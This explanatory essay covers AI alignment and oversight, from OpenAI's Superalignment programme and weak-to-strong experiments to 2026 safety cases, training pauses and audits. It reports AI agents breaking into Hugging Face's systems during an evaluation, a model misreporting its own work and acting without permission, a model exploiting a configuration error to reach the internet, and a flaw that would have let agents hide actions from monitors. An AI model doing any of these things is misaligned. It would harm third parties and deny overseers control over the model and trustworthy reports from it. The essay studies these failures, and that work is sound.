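### OpenAI's Superalignment programme

In July 2023, OpenAI announced that it would try to solve the main technical problems of aligning a superintelligence within four years. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the programme, called Superalignment. OpenAI promised the programme 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, and admitted that nobody yet knew how to steer or control a superintelligent AI. It was thus claiming to care and to have a plan, but not to be ready.

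OpenAI had a narrower goal than CEV. It wanted systems much smarter than people to follow human intent. That is a reasonable aim for a supervised system, but it doesn't specify whose intent the system should follow or what it should do when people ask for something they would regret.

OpenAI did not yet have a method for making a superintelligence aim at this, so it proposed a way to find one. The team would build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human, then use large amounts of computing power to have it work on the rest of the problem. To train it, they would use AI systems to help judge the work of other AI systems. They would then search the trained system for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings. They also planned to test their techniques on models deliberately trained to be misaligned, so that a failure to detect the misalignment would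 be visible.

The team's best-known experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by Collin Burns and colleagues, tackled the question of whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger system. They had no superhuman AI, so they let a model at the level of GPT-2 stand in for people and GPT-4 stand in for the superintelligence. The weak model labelled training examples, with many mistakes, and GPT-4 learned from those labels. Burns and colleagues then measured how much of the gap between the two models the student had closed:

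gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak supervisor).

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, GPT-4 gets 90% after training on correct answers, and the student gets 78%. The student has then recovered 18 points of the 30-point gap, or 60%. In the actual experiment, GPT-4 usually did better than its supervisor, and with an improved method it performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It recovered much less when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

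This was a good experiment because the student might have done no better than its teacher. But Burns and colleagues could measure the result only because they had the correct answers, which nobody has for a question that only a superintelligence can answer. GPT-4 had also learned a lot about these tasks from human writing before the weak model taught it. An AI with abilities beyond any human writer's might not have that advantage.

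OpenAI set itself a demanding test, counting the problem as solved only if the evidence convinced other researchers in machine learning and safety. The programme never got far enough for them to judge. OpenAI also did not promise to stop building more capable models if the team failed after four years.

In May 2024, about ten months after the team was announced, Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, which dissolved the team and moved its work into other groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised 20%. OpenAI had pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so even the full amount would have become a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more. If the total grew tenfold, the team's share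 would fall to 2%.

Leike was on one side of a dispute, and the programme's end doesn't show that its research was going badly. It does show that an announcement of people, money and a deadline was poor evidence that the work would continue. Pachocki now wants to build an automated researcher, as the team did, and work with it on alignment. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* raised an objection to this approach that still applies. The approach works only if progress is slow and coordinated enough for weaker AIs to help align stronger ones, and it could easily leave developers unsure whether they had succeeded and under pressure to go ahead.

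### What the leading developers could show in 2026

Part of the answer comes from the leading companies, where researchers said in September 2026 that alignment was still unsolved. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. A few days later, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's team for stress-testing alignment, agreed with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company with a warning that the industry was racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* quotes him as writing, "We do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

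These statements are unusually good evidence, because both men know their companies' unpublished work and their employers had little to gain from the admission. A company that wanted to impress customers would hardly choose to say it had no plan, even if warnings may make its product sound powerful. Pachocki was talking about the speed of future scaling and Hubinger about superintelligence. Neither said that present models were too dangerous to use, and Hubinger said he thought Anthropic was trying its best.

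Anthropic and its rivals have plans for their next few models. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic intended to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them. A company can have a detailed plan like this without knowing what it would do about a machine far more intelligent than its staff.

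The developers' targets are written descriptions of good conduct. Anthropic trains its model Claude on a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI uses a similar specification. Pachocki distinguishes "goal alignment", in which the AI tries to do what someone has asked, from "value alignment", in which it holds to general principles when instructions are unclear or the situation is new. He hopes for an AI with honesty, integrity and love for humanity. Most people would recognise and approve of such a character in familiar situations, but that description doesn't specify what the AI should do with the power to remake the world. The developers may not need an answer yet, if they can keep people in charge of the AI.

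They also cannot be sure that a model's training fits the written target. Anthropic plans to check a representative sample of its training data and rewards for glaring conflicts with the constitution, of the sort Claude can detect. This check is sensible, but it could miss subtle conflicts and any flaw that Claude shares with its training data.

Pachocki describes two main methods and a weakness in each. One is to reward a model for following the written principles while it learns to complete tasks. This works well on average but depends on which situations come up in training. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored other limits that OpenAI had tried to teach them elsewhere. The other method relies on the good conduct a model has absorbed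 from human writing. But if developers then train the model hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to twist its well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever achieves them.

Pachocki says there is no satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations, and he doesn't expect one soon without help from more powerful AI. Developers therefore depend on testing their models and watching what they do. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. The company avoids training this text directly, so that the model isn't rewarded for hiding bad intentions there. By September this method was becoming less effective. Models mix their reasoning with messages that developers do have to supervise, have become better at controlling their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down.

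In 2026, testing caught some serious problems and missed others. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that, once staff began to use it, failed in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

Tests did catch the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more often dishonest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Only weeks earlier, Pachocki had written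 that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than the model before it. So a developer can't assume that an improvement in one model will carry over to the next, even when the two are closely related.

OpenAI also began to set out what a safety case for training should contain. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any major training run of the kind that rewards a model for completing tasks. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation. Its guidelines, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains, include:

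- penalising models that cheat on training tasks;
- tracking whether a model can tell that it is being tested, and setting levels that block further progress;
- keeping records of an agent's actions that nobody can alter;
- pausing a run automatically when a monitor detects serious trouble.

They cover only this stage of training, not what happens when staff or customers use the model. They also require senior staff to approve a run and invite dissenters to explain in advance how it might go wrong. Thezvi thought they would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed them in full, but would still not be enough for a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wanted a model's attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even if something stopped it. That seems right, because even a failed escape attempt disproves the claim that the AI wouldn't try to escape.

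By November, OpenAI was relying mainly on containment during training. It explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It cut its most advanced training off from the live internet and had teams of its strongest models try to break out. This is a proper test of containment because a failure would be visible, but it covers only the models OpenAI already has.

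### Who checked, and who could say stop

Outsiders had examined some of this work by late 2026. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

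The weakness they found matters more than a single bug would suggest, because OpenAI's approach depends on having several layers of protection. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of getting out of its sandbox and monitors miss 5% of escapes. If the two failures are independent, an unnoticed escape has a probability of

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

If half of all escapes also switch off the monitor, the probability rises to 0.01 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.00525, or about one in 190, even though both layers are as strong as before when tested separately. These figures are invented, but they show why a safety case has to include evidence about how safeguards fail together.

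METR also studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because of help from AI. This was an outside check on the company's speed, but it did not test the company's safety.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has a panel of experts grade the companies. In the July 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe, although the best ones got a C or C+ overall. The index relies largely on what companies publish or choose to disclose. A good grade therefore wouldn't prove that a system was safe, but a consistently bad one is a reason to doubt that a company has a convincing plan it hasn't disclosed. The July 2025 grades predate most of the measures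 described above.

Companies have begun to stop or delay work for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards even during development if a model reaches a "Critical" level of danger. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might reach that level in cybersecurity, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

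OpenAI has stopped work when something went wrong, and by its own account the September pause set it back against competitors. This is better evidence of concern than any statement. It is less clear that OpenAI was following a rule that would bind it in a harder case. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra as normal business, because the model would not have been good for users. A company has commercial reasons not to sell a model that lies about its work, but those reasons might not apply to a superintelligence, which could be extremely useful until it became dangerous.

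Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and longer if its safety work was not satisfactory by January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he thought pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Because this promise depends on what Anthropic believes, outsiders can't tell in advance which test result would make it stop.

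Outsiders also couldn't easily confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or would see the day training began. The newsletter accepts that the schedule probably did change, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, since an index was adding the company that day, but it makes the delay hard to treat as an obvious sacrifice.

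In each of these cases, the company that wanted to train the model also decided when it was safe to continue. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership may reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. Amodei has called for stronger oversight, in which evaluators inside each company have employee-like access, and government agencies or organisations they license carry out mandatory testing.

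In November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Perplexity is harder to dispute than a company's general impression of its own model, provided everyone uses the same text and counts words the same way. But it measures only ability, so the proposal still needs an agreed test of whether people can monitor a model. OpenAI wants that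 to be the main condition for passing the first threshold.

### The case for improving safety one model at a time

If Leike, now at Anthropic, is right that developers can improve their safeguards along with their models, a project can begin without a finished theory, and it would be unfair to call it unready for lacking one. Engineers built steam engines for more than a century before anyone understood thermodynamics, and they learned a lot from boiler explosions.

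Some recent evidence supports this side. Ryan Greenblatt told Transformer that basic methods for using AI to help supervise AI had worked better than he expected. Researchers also build "model organisms", models with a deliberately induced fault, to study misalignment and compare remedies before the problem causes trouble elsewhere. Garriga-Alonso, who thinks developers can learn from repeated failures, also argues that new models are too expensive and improve too slowly during training for any one of them to suddenly overpower everyone else.

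Pachocki adds that the most useful safety techniques came from work on more capable systems. Nobody could have invented chain-of-thought monitoring before models had a chain of thought. He also thinks people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI that others build, which he considers the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. A project that waited for a complete theory might end up studying machines that nobody would ever build, which may be roughly what happened to MIRI.

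This approach assumes that developers notice failures, that the failures leave them able to respond, and that they have time to fix one model before they or a rival build the next. A simple model shows how much depends on noticing. Let F be the number of serious faults in a system. Each new version introduces n faults, and developers find and remove a fraction r of the old ones, so

F(next) = (1 − r) × F(now) + n.

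Over many versions, F settles at n / r. If each version adds 20 faults and developers remove 80% of the old ones, about 25 remain. If models become harder to monitor and developers remove only 20%, the number rises to 100, even though each version still adds only 20. Pachocki's report that monitoring is getting weaker is therefore a direct problem for the gradual approach, although he hopes to reverse the trend. A low average number of faults would also not be reassuring if one of them were fatal.

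Yudkowsky's side assumes the opposite. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that capability will jump sharply when general AI arrives and that people will have only one attempt. If models passed well beyond human ability in small steps, and each step's failures remained visible and repairable, that would be strong evidence against this view. Leike himself says researchers are still working "on easy mode", so this test hasn't happened yet. Amodei also expects trouble to be most likely as systems go from less powerful than people to more powerful.

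The events of 2026 partly fit the gradual view. OpenAI found new failures, fixed what it could and withheld a model, and nobody lost control permanently. But the Hugging Face incident harmed a company that had not agreed to take part in the experiment, and the tests sometimes failed to give warning when they should have.

Several findings would count strongly against the gradual approach of going model by model. Developers might discover that a model had behaved well only because it recognised their tests, or that a safeguard that worked reliably on one model failed without warning on the next. Serious failures might be more common in use than in testing. Developers could also find themselves unable to stop when they wanted to, because a competitor would carry on. Supporters of the gradual approach can say now which of these results would make them halt and how bad it would have to be, which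 is much easier to agree on before a valuable model is waiting for release.
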